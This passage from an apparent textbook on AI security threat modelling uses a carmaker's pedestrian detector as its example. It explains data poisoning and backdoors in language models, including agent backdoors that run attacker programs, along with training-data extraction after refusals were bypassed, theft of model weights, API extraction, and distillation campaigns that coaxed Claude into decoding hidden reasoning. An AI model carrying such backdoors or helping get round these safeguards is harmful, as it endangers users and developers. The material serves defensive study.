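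The supply-chain gap exists because none of the three methods has a symbol for a third-party software library or a list of threats to go with it. A carmaker could fill the gap by adding the annotation supplier and all third-party software to the diagram by hand. Excessive agency and misinformation are harder to add. They need no attacker, and the danger is that people rely on output nobody has checked, which a data-flow diagram is badly suited to show.

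The comparison has limits, most of which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only one system. The researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP category and left out doubtful matches, so the methods may have found somewhat more than the table shows. Using OWASP categories also gives ThreatFinderAI some advantage, because one of its catalogues comes from OWASP, but the tool still missed five of the nine categories.

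Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the best marks on all seven questions, and all three methods got their worst marks for threats that involve people. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". But the seven had only read a report on the results, not used the methods, so their marks for effort are guesses. When asked what would make them adopt a method, they mentioned templates, short training sessions and a connection to their existing task-tracking software.

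The choice of participants may matter as much as the method. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models. A machine learning background showed no statistically significant link with such worries. This is weak evidence at best, because the sample was small and some participants were recruited at a security conference. Still, it fits the ordinary experience that people who build a thing think first about making it work, and it is a reason to involve both professions in identifying threats.

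Language models can now draft threat lists, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Jedrzejewski and colleagues to have one write a threat model and keep it up to date. Beyer, who works at the security firm Oak Security, warns that careless use yields generic lists, unsupported assumptions about the system, and attack plans that are "structurally elegant yet operationally implausible". This is a practitioner's opinion, given without measurements in a paper that promotes the firm's own method. Two easy precautions follow from the warning. Each threat can be linked to a document or a part of the diagram, and experienced people can judge severity. A language model given only the fact that the carmaker trains a pedestrian detector can easily suggest data poisoning, but somebody has to tell it that nobody checks the supplier's boxes.

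## Threats to training data

Training data are an asset that other people can corrupt or read. Someone may change the carmaker's annotated images so that the network misses pedestrians, or find out whose photographs the carmaker used. A break-in at the image store would allow both, and a security engineer would list that threat for any store of files. Two other attacks are possible only because the data are used to train a model. An outsider can supply poisoned material that the developer then collects, and a user of the finished model can infer training data from its outputs.

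### Three aims of a poisoner

A saboteur who scatters wrong boxes through the training set makes the detector worse at everything. The carmaker would probably notice, because it tests the detector before release. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this kind of damage in language models in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained pairs of models, one on clean text and one on text in which they had corrupted a known share, and compared how well each predicted new clean text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Other things being equal, a saboteur must therefore corrupt more data to do the same damage to a larger training set.

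An attacker can also poison training data to make a detector fail on particular inputs. For example, the supplier's employee could delete the boxes around people pushing bicycles. Such people are rare, so the detector's average score would hardly change, and the carmaker would have to test the detector on them separately to find the problem. Even that test would fail if the same employee had worked on the test images, because the boxes would be missing there too and the detector would be scored as correct for ignoring these people.

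A backdoor acts only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing pictures. They worked on 97% to 100% of images with the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. The trigger can be an everyday sight, such as the person holding an umbrella overhead in *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on object detectors. The attack's success levelled off once poisoned images made up more than 0.9% of the training set, and normal detection did not suffer. If a braking function had such a backdoor, people using umbrellas in the rain could trigger it without the attacker being present.

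| | General sabotage | Particular inputs | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A saboteur at the annotation supplier | An employee who wants the cars to fail | An outsider who uploads street photographs |
| Access | A large share of the boxes | The boxes around one group of people | Some of the images, and usually the street later |
| Vulnerability | Nobody checks deliveries | Nobody checks deliveries, and the tests reuse the supplier's boxes | The carmaker collects photographs from strangers |
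| Incident | The detector misses pedestrians of all kinds | The detector misses people pushing bicycles | The detector misses people when the trigger is in view |
| Harm | Retraining costs, or collisions if the tests fail too | A collision | A collision, possibly at a place the attacker picks |

### The two-level objective

In the usual formal description, the attacker chooses data and the developer then trains on them:

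attacker: choose Q so that A(θ̂) is as large as possible

developer: θ̂ is the θ that minimises (1 − ε) × L_P(θ) + ε × L_Q(θ)

θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, and θ̂ for the weights that training produces. P is the clean data and Q the attacker's data. ε (epsilon) is the attacker's share of all the data, so 0.001 means one example in a thousand. L_P(θ) is the average error of a model with weights θ on the clean data. L_Q(θ) is its average error on the attacker's data, counting the attacker's labels as correct. A is the attacker's score for the finished model. Halder and colleagues analyse the quantity in the developer's line. The developer minimises it by training on everything in the store, without knowing that Q exists.

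The three aims differ only in A. For general sabotage, A is the error on clean data. For the bicycle example, A is the error on pictures of people pushing bicycles. For a backdoor, A rewards wrong outputs on inputs with the trigger and penalises any change in outputs on other inputs, because a visible drop in quality would reveal the attack.

Halder and colleagues prove that if the errors vary smoothly with the weights around a clear best solution, a small ε generally raises the error on clean data in proportion to ε². A tenth as much poison would then add a hundredth as much error. In their own language models, however, the error rose with powers of ε that were not whole numbers. The researchers suspect that rare but informative examples are responsible, and can reproduce the effect in a simplified model.

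The developer's line also suggests why a backdoor might need very little poison. When the attacker removes boxes around people pushing bicycles, the poisoned examples have to outweigh clean examples with the correct boxes. If a trigger never occurs in the clean data, no clean examples contradict the poisoned ones, so a flexible enough model can lower L_Q without raising L_P, however small ε is. But this argument assumes perfect training. It doesn't show how many poisoned examples a model must see before it learns the rule, which can only be determined by experiment.

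Real attackers rarely solve their half of the problem exactly, because they would need the developer's clean data and training method. Instead, they make examples of the behaviour they want and hope the model learns it. In the Intel method's terms, they influence the weights but do not set them.

### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of poisoned language models mostly assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the share matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces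 of words) per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations. They trained each combination three times, with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

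The implanted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. To measure it, the researchers used 300 text excerpts to compare the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents never produced a working backdoor.

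The number of documents needed is only nearly constant across model sizes. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, 250 documents produced a final rise of about 240 in the smallest model and between about 400 and 520 in the three larger ones. With 500 documents, the four curves almost coincide. The smallest model was therefore the hardest to poison with 250 documents, whereas it would have been the easiest if poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data.

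Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two settings that needed less compute. In one, a backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to comply with harmful requests when it saw the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference in the fine-tuning setting.

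The study has large gaps, most of which it lists. Gibberish is a mild harm. The models trained from scratch never went through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, so nobody knows whether their backdoors would have survived it. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far the trend continues beyond that size. The researchers also put the documents into the training set themselves, whereas Anthropic says that getting material included is an attacker's main difficulty, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

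### Why a percentage misleads

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, which was 12 billion tokens (20 for each of its 600 million parameters). The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned share was 0.00016%.

Suppose a developer's threat model says that an attacker needs 0.1% of the data. The table compares that assumption with the result.

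| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents the attacker needs at 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
| Documents that sufficed | 250 | 250 |
| Overestimate | 29 times | 620 times |

The attacker's work stays the same for the larger model while the developer's gets harder, so the developer would be wrong to conclude that the larger model is about 22 times harder to poison. If all documents had the same length, the largest training set would contain about 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents.

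Percentages of poisoned data are a reasonable measure for general sabotage, where the damage does depend on the share poisoned. They also indicate how well an attacker can hide. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the usual assumption is 5% or less because an outsider has to avoid alerting whoever builds the model. A malicious model builder doesn't have this constraint and can poison all of the data. A carmaker that buys a finished detector should therefore not assume any upper limit on the share of poisoned data.

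Results from 2026 support measuring poisoning by the number of examples rather than their share of the data, but they do not support 250 as a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to implant a hidden action in an agent, a language model that can operate other software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 23 examples were enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters when the attacker trained only a small add-on to it, and that 15 or fewer were enough for a model with 7 billion.

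Model size does not have a consistent effect either. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers succeeded in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that they had planted a backdoor in AI agents by poisoning only the pretraining data, the large body of text a language model is first trained on. The post-training that turned the models into agents was clean. The backdoor made the agent run a program of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. When the poison made up 0.1% of the data and the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters.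 Benchmark scores on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor.

This answers the question about post-training that the 250-document study left open, at least for one behaviour and for small models. It also shows how much more poison a harder behaviour can require. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger that the attacker has to plant, the backdoor fired on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. That figure comes from a single run, and the backdoor fired slightly less often in a run with 20 times as much poison. A threat model that includes the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack should therefore also specify the behaviour and the stage of training.

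### Getting poison into the data

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do so. The first exploits the fact that many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, from which each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, so anyone can buy those domains and choose what later visitors receive. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of roughly 400 million images. The second attack exploits the predictable times at which dataset makers copy Wikipedia.

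The vulnerability in the first attack is that nobody checks whether the downloaded picture is the one the dataset's maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for every file. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined have since done so. A carmaker that uses a public dataset can check its downloads against the published hashes. This would not help against the supplier's employee, who deletes the boxes before anyone computes the hashes.

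Researchers have since found a route that needs no purchase. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined public comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they do not own. They estimated the chance that a comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three figures:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

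The first is the share of web pages that have comments, the second is the share of comments that survive plain-text extraction, and the third is the share of the resulting documents that pass the language and quality filters. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the data would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

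That estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, for ethical reasons, so the figure doesn't account for spam protection that their page scans could not detect. They also used only one openly published set of filters. Their test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

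The results of the two studies from 2026 also conflict on what happens after post-training. Graf and colleagues used poison that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. At 0.1% of the data, it shifted the preferences of their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, by 19 percentage points. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduced the shift to 2.6 points, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues, however, found that their backdoor got stronger with model size. Part of the difference may be that training data contains a lot of clean text about cars, which can counteract a brand preference, but little that would counteract a trigger.

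### Finding out what the data contained

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a given document or picture was in the training set. The source can be anyone with access to the model's probabilities, and the vulnerability is that training raises the probability a model assigns to the texts it trained on. The attacker checks the probability the model assigns to the document, preferably compares it with the probability from a similar model not trained on it, and guesses "member" if the first is unusually high. The incident is that an outsider learns what was in the set. The harm depends on what the set contains. If it consisted of footage from outside a clinic, membership would reveal that somebody had been there.

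Researchers have struggled to measure how well this works because the members and non-members in many tests also differed in other ways, such as their date. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by repeating one official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random to include. They then compared the resulting model with the released version, which had trained on the same data apart from the substitutions.

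For documents that the model had seen once, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 76.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, it caught 3.8% of members. If 100 of 10,000 suspected documents were in the training set, the attack would identify about four of them and wrongly flag 99 others. Even this performance required a comparison model that no outsider would have. Without a comparison model, the attacks stayed within seven percentage points of guessing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues likewise found that strong attacks work but remain limited in practical settings (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025).

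Training data is easier to detect when the attacker has more evidence. Banaei and colleagues calculate that a statistical test with 13 matched pairs has an 80% chance of detecting that a developer trained on a whole collection. The attack also caught most members once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. A photographer whose entire archive went into the set could probably prove it with a good comparison model, though someone who appears in one street photograph is fairly safe from this attack.

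Extraction recovers the training data themselves. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested it on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for the continuation. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, nearly word for word, without needing to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After bypassing the refusals, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

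In this case the source is a user with ordinary access, and the vulnerability is that the model has memorised passages and its safeguards do not reliably block them. The incident occurs when the model outputs the text, harming the author and the developer, who may face a copyright claim. The novel is an extreme example. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less. A famous book probably also appears many times in the training data, which would fit the effect of repetition that Banaei and colleagues measured.

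*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) cautions that a model in such tests can reproduce a passage because it is predictable or already in the prompt, so researchers should compare the result with similar text from outside the training set. This objection is stronger when the model reproduces a short passage than when it reproduces most of a novel from its opening. Extraction of this kind is hardly a concern for the pedestrian detector, because it outputs boxes rather than pictures.

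### Causes that need no attacker

Carlini and colleagues note that neural networks cope well with large amounts of random error in their labels, although a tiny amount of deliberate error can do serious damage. Honest mistakes can also do harm, because they are often not random. Suppose the carmaker's images should contain a million boxes, 2,000 of them around people pushing bicycles. If annotators forget 0.2% of all boxes at random, about four of those 2,000 will be missing. If the instructions say "mark pedestrians" and the annotators decide that someone with a bicycle is a cyclist, all 2,000 will be missing, even though the overall error rate is still 0.2%.

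The second dataset is identical to the one the malicious employee would have produced. The source is now an unclear instruction, and the access is the annotators' normal work. The rest of the chain is the same, as it is with the tired annotator who skips the same boxes. A second annotator would help only if the instructions were also better, since two people can misread the same sentence.

An unrepresentative sample is harder to spot because every example in it may be correct. If the carmaker films in one sunny city from May to August, the training set will contain few people in heavy coats and few pedestrians at dusk. The source of the threat is the collection plan, and the vulnerability is that nobody compares the images with the roads where the cars will drive. The incident happens in November, when the network fails to mark a man in a dark coat, and the car may hit him. In the two-level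 objective, ε is zero and training minimises L_P as it should, but P does not match conditions on the road.

Cleaning the data can make this worse. A filter that throws out dark and blurred pictures removes the scenes the detector most needs. Carlini and colleagues pass on a similar warning that filters meant to remove offensive material from web data can also remove accounts of the experiences of marginalised people.

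Labelling errors and gaps in the sample are both threats under the broad ISO/IEC definition, which does not require intent. But MITRE's ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning cover only attacks, so an analyst who works from them will usually find neither cause. ETSI does mention incomplete data. The carmaker's team therefore has to add both causes by hand and assign someone to look for them.

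## Theft of and tampering with trained models

When training ends, the carmaker needs to keep outsiders from copying the finished model file (secrecy) and to make sure every car runs exactly the file it tested (integrity). An attacker can break either one alone. A competitor who copies the file doesn't change the original, and an intruder can replace the file without reading it. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, lists copies of the model, worse performance and targeted attacks as the consequences of stolen or altered weights.

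### Copying the weights

The most direct way to steal a model is to copy its weights from a computer that stores them. This gives the thief an exact copy, but it requires read access to that computer, which the thief might get through a stolen password, out-of-date software or a bribed employee.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why the weights of a leading language model are worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running a stolen model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers, but that is easier to steal and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. The developer loses its investment, and the public may also suffer if the model can do dangerous things, because nobody monitors how the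 thief uses it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building that holds them. Some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

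The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, which makes them harder to steal. One of RAND's stricter measures is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the storage system. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes. Copying a 50-megabyte pedestrian detector at that rate would take 50 seconds. The carmaker also puts a copy of the detector in every car it sells, so a competitor could get it by taking a car apart instead of breaking into the servers. The detector's secrecy therefore depends mostly on encrypting the file in the car and on how hard it is to extract the key from the car's computer.

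### Grading a thief

RAND sorts attacks on model weights into five levels by the resources and skill behind them.

| Level | Kind of operation | Who might run it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, or experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups on a low-priority job |
| 3 | Work by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
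| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, on rare occasions |

The levels classify operations rather than the people behind them. A capable group's operation counts as level 2 when it attacks whoever is careless, and may count as level 3 when it persistently targets one company. Level 3 is the most varied, since it includes both crime syndicates and angry employees. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment.

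The experts gave each of the 38 methods a feasibility score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) at each level. Each score is an estimate of the chance that a single operation using that method succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. Eight methods are probably infeasible below level 4. The scores are less reliable for the top two levels, where the experts agreed less than they did on levels 1 to 3, and for methods specific to AI, whose feasibility they considered highly uncertain.

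Each attacker level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, with a list of minimum safeguards. SL2 is meant to stop most professional opportunists but does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. For the carmaker, an industrial spy and a dishonest engineer are both level 3, so SL2 would not be enough for the servers that hold the model file. The grade does not show whether anyone wants the file, which is why NIST rates an attacker's intent and targeting separately from capability.

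A developer can use such levels to state which attackers it promises to withstand. RAND noted in 2024 that several AI companies had published policies tying security to a model's capabilities, but without concrete plans for security measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now provides a first version of requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand level 5, the hardest level. Developers can commit to meeting these requirements, but the standard's publication is not evidence that any of them has reached that level.

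RAND later applied the same five levels to know-how about training. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, someone can reveal this know-how in a brief conversation or by leaving it on a screen, so securing one file does not protect it.

### Rebuilding a model from its answers

In model extraction, an attacker sends the model questions and tries to calculate its weights from the answers. This requires only an ordinary customer's access through an API (an interface that lets other programs use the model), not access to the server. The developer is the main victim, since it paid to train a model whose weights others may now be able to work out.

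Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract precise information from commercial language models this way. They recovered only the last layer, and even that not exactly. For a prompt p, that layer calculates:

scores = W × g(p)

Here g(p) is a list of h numbers that the rest of the model computes from the prompt. W is the table of weights in the last layer, with h columns and one row for each token the model can produce. The result is a score for every token, and a higher score makes the token more likely to come next.

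The weakness is that h, the width of the model, is much smaller than the number of tokens. An answer may contain tens of thousands of scores, but only h of them can vary independently. Similarly, a point on a tabletop has three coordinates in the room, but two are enough to locate it if the position of the table is known. Once the attacker has collected h independent answers, every further answer is a combination of those, so counting the independent answers reveals h. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count levelled off at 2,048, the model's actual width.

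The attacker can also use the same answers to recover W × G, where G is an unknown h × h table. Carlini and colleagues prove that the attacker cannot separate W from G exactly in models of the usual design.

Commercial APIs did not return the scores of all tokens. OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time, enough to put them in the top five with a fixed reference token. They then calculated how each token's score differed from the reference token's, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

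| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 (width 1,024) | $4 |
| babbage | $2 (width 2,048) | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 (width withheld) | $2,000, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 (width withheld) | $8,000, estimated |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the widths. The researchers chose not to extract the last layer of the two larger models, and they deleted the data from the attack. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense is to stop customers from adjusting scores and seeing probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack cost about ten times as much.

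Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, but they thought the theft might make other attacks on the same model easier. The result matters mostly because it showed that two harmless-looking API options could leak weights at all.

### Training a rival on the outputs

Distillation doesn't require access to the original weights. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student has different weights but behaves similarly. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling another company's model without permission is a threat. The attacker needs only the access a customer has, but on a huge scale, which usually means using many accounts.

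In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In a letter of 10 June that Reuters saw, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

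Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives larger figures. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals, on the assumption that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
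| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different lengths of time, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily traffic was more than three times as high. The June figure for Alibaba covers some of the same weeks as the September one, so adding them would count those weeks twice.

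Much of this traffic was meant to extract Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, which are especially useful for training. Claude's API returned a coded reference to the raw reasoning instead of the text. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into text.

People other than the developer are also harmed. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Some requests contained live passwords and internal company code, which Moonshot's customers had never agreed to send to Anthropic. Anthropic also argues that a student model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards against misuse, so misuse of the student could harm the public.

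A single request in such a campaign can look innocent, so Anthropic looks for patterns across many requests, such as thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It now has Claude summarise its reasoning before answering, which makes the transcripts less useful to a thief. It also now asks suspicious customers to prove their identity.

OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek, in a February letter to a US congressional committee (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*), and against Moonshot, in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The NSA, CISA and FBI went further on 8 September, when they named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting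 Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

The Chinese government rejects these accusations. In July its Ministry of Commerce said that they lacked evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry called the September claims "groundless", and Moonshot declined to comment on them, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. Before the September disclosures, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers saw no evidence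 for the claims about Moonshot's latest model.

The September disclosures answer part of that criticism, because they describe specific techniques and give dates and numbers of accounts. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' dates also conflict in at least one place. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but they date R1 to early 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August. The number of exchanges measures only traffic, and the two governments are arguing about how much of a student model's ability came from the teacher.

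### Altered files and borrowed models

To tamper with a trained model, an attacker must be able to write to the model file or replace it on its way to the user. In the Intel method's terms, an attacker who poisons the training data can only influence the weights, while one who controls the file can change them arbitrarily. The attacker could train the finished model a little further on doctored examples and put the result back under the old name. A programmer can review altered source code by reading it, but nobody can tell from reading millions of weights that the network now ignores, for example, people in yellow coats.

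A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code. Many Python developers have saved models in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these instructions can call almost any command on the computer. Loading an untrusted pickle file can therefore run an attacker's program before the model has processed any images. The weights may be good, in which case testing the model would not expose the malicious code. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only the weights and a description of how they are arranged.

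Developers often download a model that someone else trained and adapt it to their own task. Public repositories such as Hugging Face host these models, and almost anyone can upload one. An attacker can publish, under a name that resembles a well-known developer's, a model that scores well on the usual tests but contains a backdoor. The vulnerability is that people choose downloads by name, popularity and test scores, none of which would reveal the backdoor.

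A repository can scan its files for suspicious commands, but the number of warnings is a poor measure of how common malicious models are. Suppose that 100 of a million files contain malicious commands, and that the scanner flags all of them along with 1% of the harmless files. It will raise about 10,100 warnings, of which about 1% are correct. It will also miss every backdoor that exists only in the weights, because such a file contains no suspicious commands. A safer file format does not prevent these backdoors either, because it stores the weights unchanged.

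Tampering can also be a step towards theft. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes deliberately compromising the machine learning supply chain. Code hidden in a downloaded model runs inside the developer's network, where it may be able to find the developer's other models and send them out.

### The detector stolen, and the detector altered

Suppose a competitor buys one of the cars, gets the key out of its computer and copies the model file. The competitor can then run the detector, or use it to draw boxes on its own street pictures and train a new network on them. Training a new network this way saves the cost of annotators and makes the theft harder to prove, because the new weights are different. It also passes on the detector's mistakes. If the detector misses people pushing bicycles, those people get no boxes in the new training set, and the competitor's network learns to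 miss them too.

The carmaker loses money and its lead, and may never discover the theft. The copy also makes other attacks easier to prepare, such as the one with the patterned jacket, but people would be hurt only if someone carried out one of those attacks.

Suppose an intruder gets into a carmaker's update server and replaces the model file with one that ignores pedestrians at night. The cars install it, and when a man crosses a dark road in front of one of them, the model sends no command to brake. The intruder does not need to steal the original model, and a single replaced file reaches every car that updates. The carmaker can restore the correct file within days, but this does not undo any harm already done.

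Encryption, the main protection against the competitor, does little against this intruder if the update server also holds the encryption key. The usual protection is for the carmaker to sign each approved file digitally, using a secret key that it keeps off the update server. The car then refuses any file whose signature does not match. The car should also refuse versions older than the one it has, or the intruder could send out an old file that is properly signed but has a known fault. A signature does not protect against changes made before signing. If the carmaker built its detector on a backdoored network from a public repository, it would sign the file with the backdoor in it, and the car would accept it.

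The two threats therefore need separate entries in the carmaker's threat list, even though both involve the same model file. A severe outcome would be a large financial loss if the file were copied but deaths if it were altered, and a single severity score for the file would hide that difference.

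## Threats that arrive through a model's inputs

A carmaker can sign its model file and restrict access to its image store, but the braking function still has to take input from the camera, and anyone in the street can affect what the camera films. Similarly, a chatbot takes input from its users, and an assistant that summarises emails takes input from any stranger who sends one. An attacker can therefore influence the output through ordinary use, without stealing a password or bribing an employee, and the access logs will contain nothing unusual.

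The two main attacks of this kind are evasion, which mostly targets models that classify or detect things, and prompt injection, which targets language models.

### How a small change alters a classification

A pedestrian detector scores each candidate box in a picture and reports only the boxes that score above a threshold. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker has to alter the picture so that the pedestrian's box scores below the threshold. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score.

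When changes to the pixels are tiny, their effects on the score roughly add up. Suppose a frame has a million pixels, and brightening any one of them by one shade raises or lowers the score by 0.0001 points, depending on the pixel. Random noise of one shade per pixel typically moves the score by only about 0.1 points, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. An attacker who knows the direction of each pixel's effect can brighten some pixels and darken the rest so that every change lowers the score, for a total drop of 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 points. If the man's box scored 5 points above the threshold, the attack would remove it but the noise would not, even though the two altered frames would look much alike.

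In a real network, unlike in a sum, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so an attacker usually takes many small steps and recalculates the directions after each. The example still suggests why a carmaker learns little about evasion by testing its detector on grainy pictures.

### Digital and physical attacks

In a digital attack, the attacker changes the image data directly. On a website that accepts uploaded pictures, any user can do this by uploading an altered file. In a car, the attacker needs access to the cable or the computer behind the camera, and with that access could simply delete frames instead.

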